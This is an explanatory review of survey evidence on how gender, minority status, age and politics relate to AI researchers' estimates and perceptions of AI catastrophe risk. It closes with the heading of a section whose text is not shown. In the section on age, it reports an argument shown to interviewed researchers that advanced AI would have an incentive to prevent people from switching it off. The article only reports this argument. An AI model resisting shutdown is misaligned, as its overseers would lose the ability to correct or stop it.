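# How gender, age, politics, technology optimism and institutional trust relate to expert estimates of AI catastrophe

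## What has been measured, and in whom?

A catastrophe estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale. Estimates from people who know the technology well cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers the probability effectively zero.

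Estimates that vary this widely may reflect something besides the evidence about AI. The usual candidates are gender, age, politics, optimism about technology and trust in institutions. Any of these might be a correlate of the estimate, meaning a trait that varies with it, whether or not it causes the difference. To find out, a survey would have to ask many AI researchers for a probability and also ask about these traits. None of the main surveys does both well, and most never asked for a probability.

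### Three kinds of answer

Most stated probabilities come from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 1,321 researchers were asked how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

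Small changes in wording shift the answers. Grace and colleagues asked other randomly chosen respondents two variants of the question. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. Asking about extinction through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" raised it to 10%, which is illogical, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had found the same pattern, with fewer than 170 people answering each version. AI Impacts thought then that it might be noise, or the familiar tendency to judge a specific story more likely than a general one. With 661 and 1,321 answers in 2023, the two means still differed by about three points, more than chance would usually produce. Catastrophe estimates are therefore rather unstable, and a five-point difference between two groups of people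 is no bigger than the difference a change in wording can make.

Grace and colleagues also cite a more alarming case, in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were far lower when people had first seen the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the survey's lead author defends its methods, replies that this result has been found only once. It adds that a researcher who meant one in a million would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5.

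Another measure is whether people agree that a catastrophe is plausible. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with 32 debatable statements. One was that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed, and the rest disagreed or weakly disagreed.

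The 36% figure doesn't show how likely respondents thought a nuclear-scale catastrophe was. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may call it plausible, while someone who puts it at 10% may reject that word or the comparison to nuclear war, which some respondents said was far too strong. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, run the same summer, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of human-level AI. That is a larger share than the 36% who called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, but the two surveys reached different people.

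In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Here too, how worried the experts appear depends on which figure is quoted.

Risk perception is how likely or serious a person rates the harms of AI on a survey scale, and it includes answers to questions about worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all named more often. The team, based at University College London (UCL), presents this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in AI safety. The result is evidence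 against the idea that extinction is most researchers' main worry. But the question asks only for a top worry, and a researcher can hold a 10% catastrophe estimate and still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. The 3% also excludes answers about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, which the team put into a separate category (4%).

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that the format implies researchers have privileged access to the future, and that it reveals little about how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Grace and colleagues concede part of this, saying they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents. But probabilities are easier to compare between groups than ratings of concern, because two researchers who both answer 5% have at least given the same estimate. Grace and colleagues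 acknowledge that respondents to their own survey may have chosen "extreme concern" either for a scenario they thought likely or for one they thought unlikely but terrible.

### Who answered

Bao's doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), examined how US-based scientists who publish on AI see its risks and benefits. Bao, Calice and Brossard published a journal article from this work in 2025; O'Donovan and colleagues report that it had a sample of 2,352 scientists and a response rate of 8%. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) covers 1,013 AI experts' worries about issues such as data misuse, bias and inaccurate information. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give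 their judgements over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Its 272 participants are specialists in AI risk, nearly all of whom have worked on it for at least two years.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked researchers whether AI systems could come to have perceptions and feelings of their own. The topic is very different from catastrophe, but the survey is relevant because it recorded respondents' traits in unusual detail and sampled researchers from the same six conferences and journals, in the same year, as Grace and colleagues did. It provides the best available description of the people who supply the catastrophe estimates.

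| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents (response rate) | What it measured | Traits recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 (17%) | Stated probability | None in the published results |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Stated probability; concern ratings | Region of study, sector, citations, prior thought; gender for a subsample |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 327 analysed (about 5% of the target group) | Agreement that catastrophe is plausible | Gender, minority status, location, sector, seniority |
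| Field | Published 2025 | 111 (10%) | Agreement with statements about risk | Type of career |
| Bao | 2022 | 2,352 (8%) | Risk and benefit ratings | Political ideology, deference to scientific authority, news use |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | 582 (6.2%) | Views on AI subjective experience | Age, gender, region, politics, religiosity |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 analysed (7.6% started) | Harms chosen from a list; greatest worry | Gender, country, sector, optimism |
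| Pew Research Center | Published 2025 | 1,013 | Worry about particular harms | Gender |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Published 2026 | 272 | Priority of different risks | Gender, region, employer |

AI Impacts ran a further round in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as forthcoming.

The response rates are not all calculated the same way. The 7.6% for the UCL survey includes everyone who started it. The 4,260 people in the final analysis are about 4% of those invited, and AI Impacts prefers that figure when comparing the UCL survey with its own. The choice makes little difference in the AI Impacts survey, where 15% answered at least one question and 14% reached the last one.

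The more serious problem, shown in the last two columns, is that the surveys that asked for a probability recorded little about the respondents, while those that recorded politics or attitudes to science asked about other things. Grace and colleagues break down answers to the extinction question by only three characteristics. The median was 5% for both academics and people in industry. It was 10% for researchers who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. Those who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it.

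That last contrast needs some care, because two tables in the paper contradict each other on the related question about "extremely bad" outcomes. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance, which would put the group's median above 10%. The other table gives the same group's median as 5%.

The survey covered gender even less thoroughly. To check who had answered, the team guessed the gender of 369 randomly chosen respondents from public information. Roughly one in ten AI researchers in the survey's population is a woman, so any comparison of men's and women's views in that subsample would rely on about 37 women.

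Most researchers in the Dreksler sample are young, male and left of centre. Of those who reached the question on gender, 428 were men (85%) and 52 were women (10%). Two thirds of the sample were 35 or younger, and only 17 of 541 were over 55. On a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), 69.5% placed themselves left of the midpoint, 14% on it and 16% to the right. Of 459 researchers, 12 (2.6%) chose 8, 9 or 10, compared with 19% of the US public sample that answered the same survey.

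A dozen people are too few to show what firmly right-wing AI researchers think. Also, when nearly everyone falls in the same part of a political scale, the link between politics and opinion tends to look weaker than it would across the full range. A survey of researchers may therefore find a smaller political effect than a survey of the public, even if politics affects opinion in the same way in both groups.

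The other samples have their own tilts:

- O’Donovan and colleagues had 81% men. They surveyed only in English, although their respondents worked in 92 countries.
- Michael and colleagues had 67% men and 25% women, close to the balance in their field. But 58% of their respondents lived in the United States, against 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter.
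- In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 68% were men and 26% women, and about four fifths of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe.
- Field compares AI safety researchers with academics and engineers, but the safety group has at most about ten people in it, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much a catastrophe estimate can depend on who is asked. Before an event at Harvard University, the organisers asked their audience almost the same extinction question that researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's median answer fell in the 40 to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. Self-selection is the obvious reason, but the study also lists a small change of wording, the use of answer bands instead of free numbers, and more than two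 years of progress in AI. The gap of about 45 points is much larger than the differences among researchers by region or by how much they had already thought about the subject.

### How to read the statistics

Most findings about personal traits are correlations. A correlation coefficient is a number from -1 to +1 that describes how closely two measures move together. At +1 they rise together exactly, at -1 one falls exactly as the other rises, and at 0 they have no linear relation. Michael and colleagues use the rank-order version, which shows only whether people who rank higher on one measure tend to rank higher on the other. They found that researchers in industry tended to be less inclined to say that private firms have too much influence on the field, though with a great many exceptions. That correlation was -0.25, the strongest they found between any demographic group and any opinion.

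For a single trait, squaring the coefficient gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people that the trait accounts for statistically. The square of 0.25 is about 0.06, so working in industry accounts for about 6% of the differences in rank on that question.

In the same survey, any coefficient above 0.11 or below -0.11 counts as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. A coefficient of 0.11 explains only about 1% of the variance, so a statistically significant relationship can be weak. Each trait was also tested against 32 statements, so a trait unrelated to any of them would still be expected to reach significance once or twice by chance.

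Researchers use regression to study several traits at once. It estimates the link between each trait and the outcome while holding the other traits fixed. A standardised coefficient expresses that link in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their mean. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the catastrophe estimates had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If technology optimism had a standardised coefficient of -0.2 (an invented figure), a researcher one standard deviation more optimistic than an otherwise identical colleague would, on average, give an estimate 4.6 points lower.

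People who differ in one trait may not be otherwise alike. Confounding occurs when a third factor goes along with both the trait and the outcome and makes them look connected. Region could be such a factor. Nearly half the researchers in the Dreksler sample came originally from Asia, and Asian-educated researchers gave higher catastrophe estimates in 2023. If they also place themselves differently on a left-right scale, whose ends mean different things in China and the United States, a survey could show a political gap that is really a regional one. Regression can correct for this only if the survey recorded region.

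The causation may also be reversed. Grace and colleagues say of their finding on prior thought that people may think a great deal about AI because they are already concerned.

Sample size sets a limit of its own. Take the 52 women and 428 men of the Dreksler survey, and suppose that about half of each group agrees with some statement. The 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* among *n* people is

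1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 52 this comes to 0.136, or about 14 percentage points either way. For the 428 men it is about 5 points. The margin for the difference between the two groups combines both sources of error:

1.96 × √(0.25/52 + 0.25/428) = 0.144.

An observed gap between men and women would therefore have to exceed 14 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap were ten points, a survey of this size would detect it only a little more than one time in four. This is due more to the imbalance between men and women than to the total sample size, since splitting the same 480 people evenly would lower the threshold to 9 points. A finding of "no significant gender difference" in such a sample is thus weak evidence that men and women agree. A gap that does reach significance may well be an overestimate, because only large observed gaps can.

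The number of people answering a given question is often smaller than the full sample, because long surveys show each person only some of the questions. The closest Dreksler and colleagues came to this subject was asking whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. 263 researchers saw that question, of whom about 27 would have been women, giving a margin of error of 19 percentage points for the women's answers. The UCL survey, with roughly 770 women, could detect a gap of four or five points between the sexes, but it measured worry rather than estimates of catastrophe. Low response rates add uncertainty that margins of error don't include. Those margins are calculated as if respondents were a random draw from the whole field, but in every one of these surveys with a known response rate, more than four in five of the people invited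 did not take part.

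## Do researchers' estimates differ by gender, minority status or age?

In most surveys, women who work on AI are warier of it than men are, but the surveys rarely covered catastrophe. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers came closest, but it measured agreement rather than probability. Michael and colleagues asked whether it was "plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause" a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century. Overall, 36% agreed, compared with 46% of women and 53% of people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in NLP. These figures include some people who barely agreed, because the scale had no neutral point and Michael and colleagues told respondents to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree" if they leaned even slightly one way.

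Michael and colleagues give no figure for men when discussing this question, but one can be estimated from the other figures. The sample of 327 had 218 men, 81 women and 28 people who were non-binary or preferred not to say. If every group was equally likely to take a side, the figures of 46% for women and 36% overall mean about 33% for everyone else, most of whom are men. The gender gap is then about 13 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the true gap among NLP researchers could be close to zero or as wide as 25 points.

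The gap for minority respondents is larger than the gap for women and less likely to be due to chance. By the same arithmetic, about 30% of the rest of the sample agreed, which puts minority respondents about 23 percentage points higher. The correlation was +0.19, the only one involving the catastrophe statement among the ten strongest that Michael and colleagues found between a demographic group and an opinion. In a sample this size, chance alone would produce a correlation that large less than once in a thousand tries, so the number of statements tested is unlikely to explain it. The gap for women corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12, just over the 0.11 threshold, and could be one of the false positives that 32 tests tend to produce. Minority status accounts for only about 4% of the variance in answers, and being a woman for a little over 1%.

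The two groups probably overlap. Respondents decided for themselves whether they belonged to an under-represented minority in NLP, and a woman in a field that is two-thirds male might well count herself as part of one. Michael and colleagues report no regression that would separate the two traits, so the 46% and the 53% may partly reflect the same people. The survey also had no question about which minority the 85 people had in mind.

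Michael and colleagues suggest that both groups doubt society's ability to manage dangerous technology because technology has already harmed them disproportionately. They add that powerful AI might harm minorities more severely or sooner than everyone else. These are guesses, since the survey didn't ask anyone for reasons. They also fit everyday harms better than the event in the statement, because a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war would spare hardly anyone.

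Michael and colleagues think that 36% understates serious concern about AI, because some respondents found the comparison with nuclear war too strong. Others said that AI doesn't make decisions at all, because every such decision traces back to the people who chose the training data, architecture, tests and deployment. A researcher with that objection could disagree with the statement and still fear the disaster it describes. In the published version of the paper, Michael and colleagues also advise reading all the answers as something between sincere belief and a signal of which camp a person belongs to.

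The women in this survey do not seem to have expected more powerful AI than the men did. Of the women, 37% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 58% of the men. People who rejected that idea also tended to doubt that recent progress was leading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined but which usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. So if women are more willing to call a catastrophe plausible, greater faith in the technology's power is unlikely to be the reason. Agreement with the catastrophe statement also tended to go with a low opinion of the field. An analysis of which opinions vary together grouped it with the views that most NLP research is scientifically dubious and that work on explaining models is on the wrong track. That grouping accounts for only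 about 5% of the differences between respondents, so it is weak evidence.

### No published probabilities by gender

For catastrophe estimates themselves there is no comparison to report, because neither AI Impacts nor Field has published a breakdown by gender or age.

AI Impacts' 2023 data would allow only a rough comparison of men's and women's estimates. Only about half of all respondents saw the main version of the extinction question, which would leave about 18 women and 160 men in the subsample whose gender the team guessed. The estimates varied so widely that the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, a large gap given that the overall average was only 16%.

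If one researcher in ten is a woman, a survey needs about 1,800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap between men's and women's average estimates. AI Impacts got 1,321, so recording everyone's gender would have helped, but the sample would still have been somewhat too small. With equal numbers of men and women, about 330 of each would be enough.

### Gender gaps among experts and the public

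The evidence on general attitudes is much better. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares Pew Research Center's US-based experts with 5,410 US adults who answered many of the same questions in 2024. Most of the answers below are about expected benefits, the last two are about worry, and none is a catastrophe estimate.

| Answer | Expert men | Expert women | Men in the public | Women in the public | Odds ratio, experts | Odds ratio, public |
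|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| AI's effect on medical care will be positive | 89% | 72% | 54% | 34% | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Would one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% | 18% | 9% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
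| AI designers take women's perspectives into account | 50% | 27% | 33% | 22% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Highly worried about loss of human connection | 35% | 45% | 52% | 63% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

McClain and colleagues conclude that gender gaps are more pronounced among experts, but percentage points exaggerate the contrast. On the headline question about AI's effect on the country, men and women differ by 27 points among experts and 10 among the public. Only 17% of the public expects AI to be good for the country, which leaves little room for a wide gap.

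The odds ratios in the table, calculated from the rounded percentages, allow for this. The odds of an answer are the share who gave it divided by the share who didn't, so 63% among expert men gives odds of 63 to 37, or about 1.7. The odds ratio divides the odds for whichever sex gave the answer more often by the odds for the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. By this measure the experts' gap is still wider in every row but one, though usually not by much. For excitement about AI, the ratio is 2.6 among experts and 2.3 among other people. So female and male experts differ in roughly the same way as other women and men, but somewhat more. The gap persists among experts, though one might have expected it to disappear if it came from women knowing less about the technology.

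Some of the widest gaps between male and female experts were in their views of how AI would affect particular areas of life. Among experts, 68% of men and 42% of women expected AI to be good for school education. For the environment, the figures were 43% and 18%, and for the economy, 74% and 57%. Men in the general public were also more hopeful than women about AI's effect on the environment and on how people do their jobs, but only about one in ten men and one in ten women expected it to be good for elections.

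The gender gap among experts is less consistent on specific worries. Female experts were far more worried than male experts about data misuse, bias and people getting inaccurate information from AI, but about equally worried about impersonation and job losses. Most of these gender differences were minimal among the public. Female experts were also more likely than male experts to want more control over how AI is used in their lives (67% against 54%).

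Gaps this size are too large to be due to chance. Pew's overall figures imply that about a quarter of its experts, or about 260 people, were women, so the 27-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Differences in the work that men and women do are a more serious possible explanation for the gap. Pew recruited authors and speakers from 21 conferences that ranged from technical research to business, policy, social science, identity and ethics. If the women came more often from the ethics and social science meetings, some of the gap would reflect field rather than gender. McClain and colleagues don't publish a comparison of men and women within the same field, but their figures by employer offer a partial check. At private companies, 63% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% at universities. Even if every man worked for a company and every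 woman for a university, this 8-point difference would explain less than a third of the gap.

This evidence includes very few minority experts. Too few Black or Hispanic experts answered the survey for Pew to report their views separately, so it interviewed some instead. One Black expert made an argument close to Michael and colleagues' second suggestion, predicting that when technology replaces workers, under-represented groups will be affected first. But that prediction was about jobs, not catastrophe, and one interview can't show how common the view is.

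Pew came closest to asking about catastrophe when it asked how likely AI is to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. Among experts, 20% answered extremely or very likely, compared with 35% of the public. McClain and colleagues discuss how experts and the public differ on this question, but not how men and women differ. "Major harm" is also a much lower bar than extinction, and someone thinking of fraud or unsafe cars could reasonably call it very likely.

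### Do women worry more about catastrophe or about present harms?

The evidence of a gender difference is stronger for present harms. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men said their greatest worry was bias, meaning unfair results from AI systems. More than 600 women and about 3,000 men answered, so a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that nearly all researchers wanted regulators to consider how AI affects different groups, and that women felt this more strongly.

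But only 8% of women named bias, so this is a difference in emphasis between two groups that mostly worry about other things.

O'Donovan and colleagues do not give separate figures for the men and women who named existential risk, though theirs is the only survey here large enough to settle whether the two groups differ. With about 3% of all respondents naming it, a gap of about 1.5 points between men and women would be statistically significant. But if fewer women than men named it, that could be because more women put bias first.

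The NLP survey allows the most direct comparison because it is the only one that asked the same people about both kinds of harm. Women differed from men more on current practice than on catastrophe. They were more likely to agree that the carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern (78% against 51%) and that releasing an easily misused system is unethical (74% against 53%). These are gaps of 27 and 21 points, compared with about 13 on nuclear-scale catastrophe. The comparison is a little unfair because the first two statements are about what researchers ought to care about or do, while the catastrophe statement is about what could happen.

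Bao's survey of US-based scientists found no significant gender difference in perceived risk from AI. For risks, it asked how likely AI was to worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties and displace workers. The benefits it asked about were a stronger economy, better health, greater national security and help against terrorism. Bao ran a regression on each set of ratings, controlling for age, politics, attitudes to science, news use, research field and breadth of collaboration. Being male had a standardised coefficient of 0.08 for benefits and 0.03 for risks. The sign of the risk coefficient would make men very slightly more worried than women.

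Bao's results rule out a large gender difference in risk ratings, even without controlling for politics. Controlling for politics would remove part of the gender gap if women are more left-wing on average and left-wing scientists see more risk. But Bao added the traits to the regression in stages, with gender and age before politics, and at that point the two together explained only 0.6% of the variance in risk ratings. That would correspond to a correlation of less than 0.1 even if gender were responsible for all of it. Gender and age explained 1.9% of the variance in benefit ratings.

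Bao found that men and women rated these risks almost identically, while Pew's female experts were about twice as likely as the men to expect AI to harm the country (23% against 12%). Pew's 27-point gender gap on benefits is also larger, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24, three times Bao's coefficient. Several differences between the surveys could explain these results. Bao collected her data in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, from people who had published academic articles, about a sixth of them in the life sciences. Pew recruited its experts through conferences in 2024. The questions also differed. A scientist can think AI is likely to displace workers and still expect it to benefit the country, and Bao's largest group of respondents (41%) rated both risks and benefits highly.

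Across the surveys, men expect more good from AI than women do. Bao's data and Pew's both show this, and in the NLP survey being a man correlated (+0.21) with believing that the field's future effect on the world will be good. Gender differences over harm are less consistent. Men and women differ on bias, data misuse and false information, but not on job losses, and Bao's risk ratings show no gender difference. Women's lower expectations of benefit therefore don't necessarily mean that they think AI is more likely to kill everyone.

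Bao's figures on ethnicity are another reason not to generalize about minorities. She grouped scientists by their pattern of answers. The groups included a skeptical one, which saw high risks and low benefits, and a supportive one, which saw the reverse. The skeptical group was 69% white and 20% Asian, while the supportive group was 54% white and 35% Asian. This conflicts with the NLP result if "minority" means anyone who is not white. But the two results may be compatible, because Asian scientists made up 30% of Bao's sample and many of them would not call themselves under-represented. Only 2% of the sample was Black and 5% Hispanic, too few for a useful comparison.

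This also contrasts with the 2023 catastrophe estimates, where researchers who took their first degree in Asia had the higher median. Bao recorded the ethnicity of scientists working in the United States, while AI Impacts recorded where people had studied, so the two groups differ considerably. But a group could worry little about inequality and lost jobs and still give a higher probability of extinction, so ratings of ordinary risks can't substitute for the missing probabilities.

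### Younger and older researchers

There is even less evidence on age, and the effects are small. Bao found that older scientists rated the risks of AI slightly lower, with a standardised coefficient of -0.09. A scientist one standard deviation older than an otherwise similar colleague rated the risks about a tenth of a point lower on Bao's seven-point scale. Age was not significantly associated with perceived benefits. Supporters of AI were 46 on average and skeptics 44, but this difference was not statistically significant.

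Early-career researchers were also more concerned about AI in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, whose breakdown by time in career is the nearest thing to a comparison of catastrophe estimates between younger and older researchers. They were more likely to say that society should invest more in AI safety research, to give at least a 5% chance to AI leading to very bad outcomes, and to give at least a 5% chance to such outcomes through loss of human control. The size of the difference varied across the three questions. Fewer than 170 people answered each version of the extinction question. If they were split into two equal halves, the margin of error on any difference between the halves would be about 15 percentage points, so the agreement in direction is more informative than the size of any one gap.

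Responses differed little by age in 97 interviews with AI researchers held in February and March 2022. The interviewer presented two arguments that advanced AI is dangerous: highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and they will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off. Researchers who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger than those who accepted them. They also had a lower average h-index, a measure of publications and citations that tends to rise over a career.

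This result seems to contradict the other two only weakly. With 97 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the interviews could easily have missed an effect as small as Bao's. The interviews also measured whether researchers accepted two arguments as valid, which is different from a risk rating or a probability. A researcher could find both arguments sound and still consider the danger remote.

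The NLP survey recorded respondents' career position and the year they first published in the field, which ranged from 1985 to 2022. Neither appears among the survey's ten strongest demographic correlations, so any link between seniority and the catastrophe statement must be no stronger than the one for minority status.

These studies compare younger and older researchers using different measures. Bao used age, the AI Impacts breakdown used time in career, and the interviewer estimated age from the date of a researcher's university degree, which measures how long ago their career began. Older scientists have usually been in the field longer and entered it in a different period, but age, experience and period of entry could each relate to views on risk in a different way. People may grow calmer as they age, and senior researchers may have more invested in the field's reputation. Those who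 entered AI decades ago also saw earlier waves of excitement fail, while recent students have known only rapid progress.

A single survey can't tell these apart, and for two of them the obstacle is a matter of algebra. Let *Y* be the year of the survey, *E* the year a person entered the field and *T* the number of years they have spent in it. Then *T* = *Y* − *E*. Suppose that a person's risk rating depends on both time in the field and year of entry:

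rating = *a* + *bT* + *cE*

Everyone answers in the same year, so *E* can be replaced by *Y* − *T*:

rating = (*a* + *cY*) + (*b* − *c*)*T*

The data determine only the difference *b* − *c*. For example, if ratings fall by 0.01 for every extra year in the field, each researcher could have become slightly less worried every year (*b* = −0.01, *c* = 0), or nobody could have changed their mind while each new intake arrived slightly more worried than the last (*b* = 0, *c* = 0.01). A larger sample would not distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same answers.

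Age is tied less rigidly to the others. A person's age equals their age when they entered the field plus *T*, so people who came to AI late could in principle show whether age matters separately from experience. But a survey would need to record both age and experience and include plenty of late entrants. These people may also be unusual in other ways, for instance because they first trained as physicists or philosophers.

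Surveying the same people again would show whether individuals change their minds, but it would not isolate the effect of a longer career, because events between the surveys could also change their estimates. For example, a researcher who answered in 2022 and again in 2024 had become two years more senior and had also seen the release of ChatGPT.

If researchers become less worried as their careers advance, today's anxious students will too, and the field's average level of concern will stay about where it is. If each new group of researchers is more worried than the last and stays that way, average concern will rise as older researchers retire.

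## Do left-leaning and right-leaning researchers see different levels of risk?

In Bao's 2022 survey, conservative AI scientists in the United States saw somewhat less risk and somewhat more benefit in AI than their liberal colleagues did. The survey measured risk perception but had no question about extinction. AI Impacts, which has collected the most catastrophe estimates, has not published a breakdown of them by respondents' politics. The evidence on whether the political gap extends to catastrophe is therefore indirect, and it is mixed.

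### The gap on social harms

Bao asked scientists to place themselves on two five-point scales from liberal to conservative, one for economic issues and one for social issues. The two sets of answers correlated at only 0.51, so she analysed them separately. She measured perceived risk by averaging each scientist's ratings of the four social harms (inequality, concentrated power, lost liberties and lost jobs), each from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain").

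In the regression, economic and social conservatism were both associated with lower perceived risk (standardised coefficients of -0.07 and -0.11, respectively) and higher perceived benefit (0.10 for both). Bao focused on results with p < 0.01, and all four coefficients met that threshold.

The unstandardised coefficients give the change in the rating for each step along a political scale. For risk they are -0.07 (economic views) and -0.12 (social views). Moving from the most liberal answer to the most conservative takes four steps on each scale:

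4 × (−0.07 − 0.12) = −0.76

A scientist with the most conservative answers would rate the risks about 0.8 points lower than an otherwise identical scientist with the most liberal ones, though given sampling error the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.0. A gap of 0.8 is slightly less than the distance between "likely" and "somewhat likely". The average rating was 4.8, and the model predicts that an otherwise average scientist would give a rating of about 5.1 if liberal on both scales and 4.3 if conservative on both, which is still above "somewhat likely".

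The same calculation applies to people whose economic and social views differ. Each figure below is the predicted difference from a scientist who gave the most liberal answer on both scales.

| Economic views | Social views | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most conservative | Most liberal | -0.28 | +0.40 |
| Most liberal | Most conservative | -0.48 | +0.40 |
| Most conservative | Most conservative | -0.76 | +0.80 |

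The first row is roughly the libertarian position of free markets and permissive social views. On these figures, a libertarian scientist would be clearly more hopeful about AI than a liberal one, but only a little less worried. These predictions assume that each step on a scale has the same effect and that the effects of economic and social conservatism add together. They also describe rare people. The average answers were 2.6 on economic issues and 2.2 on social ones, so a scientist who chose 5 on the social scale was nearly three standard deviations above the mean.

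Most scientists differ by much less than that. One step on both scales corresponds to about 0.2 points of perceived risk. The variance that the two scales explain, with the other traits held fixed, is roughly

0.07² + 0.11² + 2 × 0.07 × 0.11 × 0.51 = 0.025,

where the last term allows for the overlap between them. That is 2.5% of the differences between scientists, equivalent to a single correlation of about 0.16.

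People who followed political news closely saw more risk, and news attention had its own coefficient of 0.16. This makes the effect of politics harder to estimate. Holding news attention fixed removes part of that effect if liberal scientists read more political news and learn there about biased or intrusive AI, but removes none of it if news reading is unrelated to politics.

On the other hand, a confounder could inflate the gap, because Bao's regression did not include ethnicity or country of origin. The scientists who saw high benefits and low risks were more conservative and more often Asian than those who saw the reverse, so part of the apparent political difference could come from differences in where they grew up.

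Conservative scientists do not favour new technology more in general. Bao cites an earlier survey of synthetic biologists, who redesign living organisms, in which social conservatives saw smaller benefits in their field than others did, while perceived risk did not vary with politics. Another study found no link between nanotechnology researchers' ideology and their support for regulation. The political pattern seems to depend on which benefits and harms people associate with a technology. Two of the four benefits listed in Bao's survey were greater national security and help against terrorism, which American conservatives tend to emphasise, and the first risk listed was inequality, a traditional concern of the left. A list that included government censorship might have produced a smaller gap between left and right, or none.

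Bao, Calice and Brossard's 2025 article in the *Journal of Risk Research* groups scientists by attitude differently from the dissertation. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the article classifies 9.5% of scientists as skeptical and 29% as ambiguous, compared with 21% and 9% in the dissertation. The article may have sorted scientists and the public together, as the dissertation recommended for future work. The dissertation's skeptical group was its most liberal, so the apparent share of scientists who are both liberal and skeptical depends on the sorting method. The coefficients above don't depend on it, since Bao calculated them from the average ratings.

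### What "right-wing" means among AI researchers

The 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, about AI systems with subjective experience, is more recent and more international. In both the researcher and public samples, people further to the right were more supportive of protecting the welfare of businesses for their own sake, and less supportive of protecting the welfare of such AI systems. The link between politics and support for protecting businesses was markedly stronger among the researchers.

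On the item closest to catastrophe, 46% of researchers agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than others, and 25% disagreed. Dreksler and colleagues mention no political difference on this question, but they discuss only some of their significant results. If politics mattered as much here as in Bao's survey, a sample of this size would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting it. The analysis was also exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, so even the significant results need to be replicated.

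One of these results suggests that political labels mean different things in different groups. Researchers further to the right gave more weight to the views of policymakers and the public on whether an AI system has subjective experience. Among the US public, people further to the right tended to give less weight to almost every group, although this was significant only for scientists of the mind and philosophers. Researchers who call themselves right-wing in countries such as India or China may rarely share American conservatives' suspicion of experts and officials. The liberal and conservative scientists Bao studied all worked in the United States, so her coefficients may not apply to researchers elsewhere.

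### Would the gap extend to extinction?

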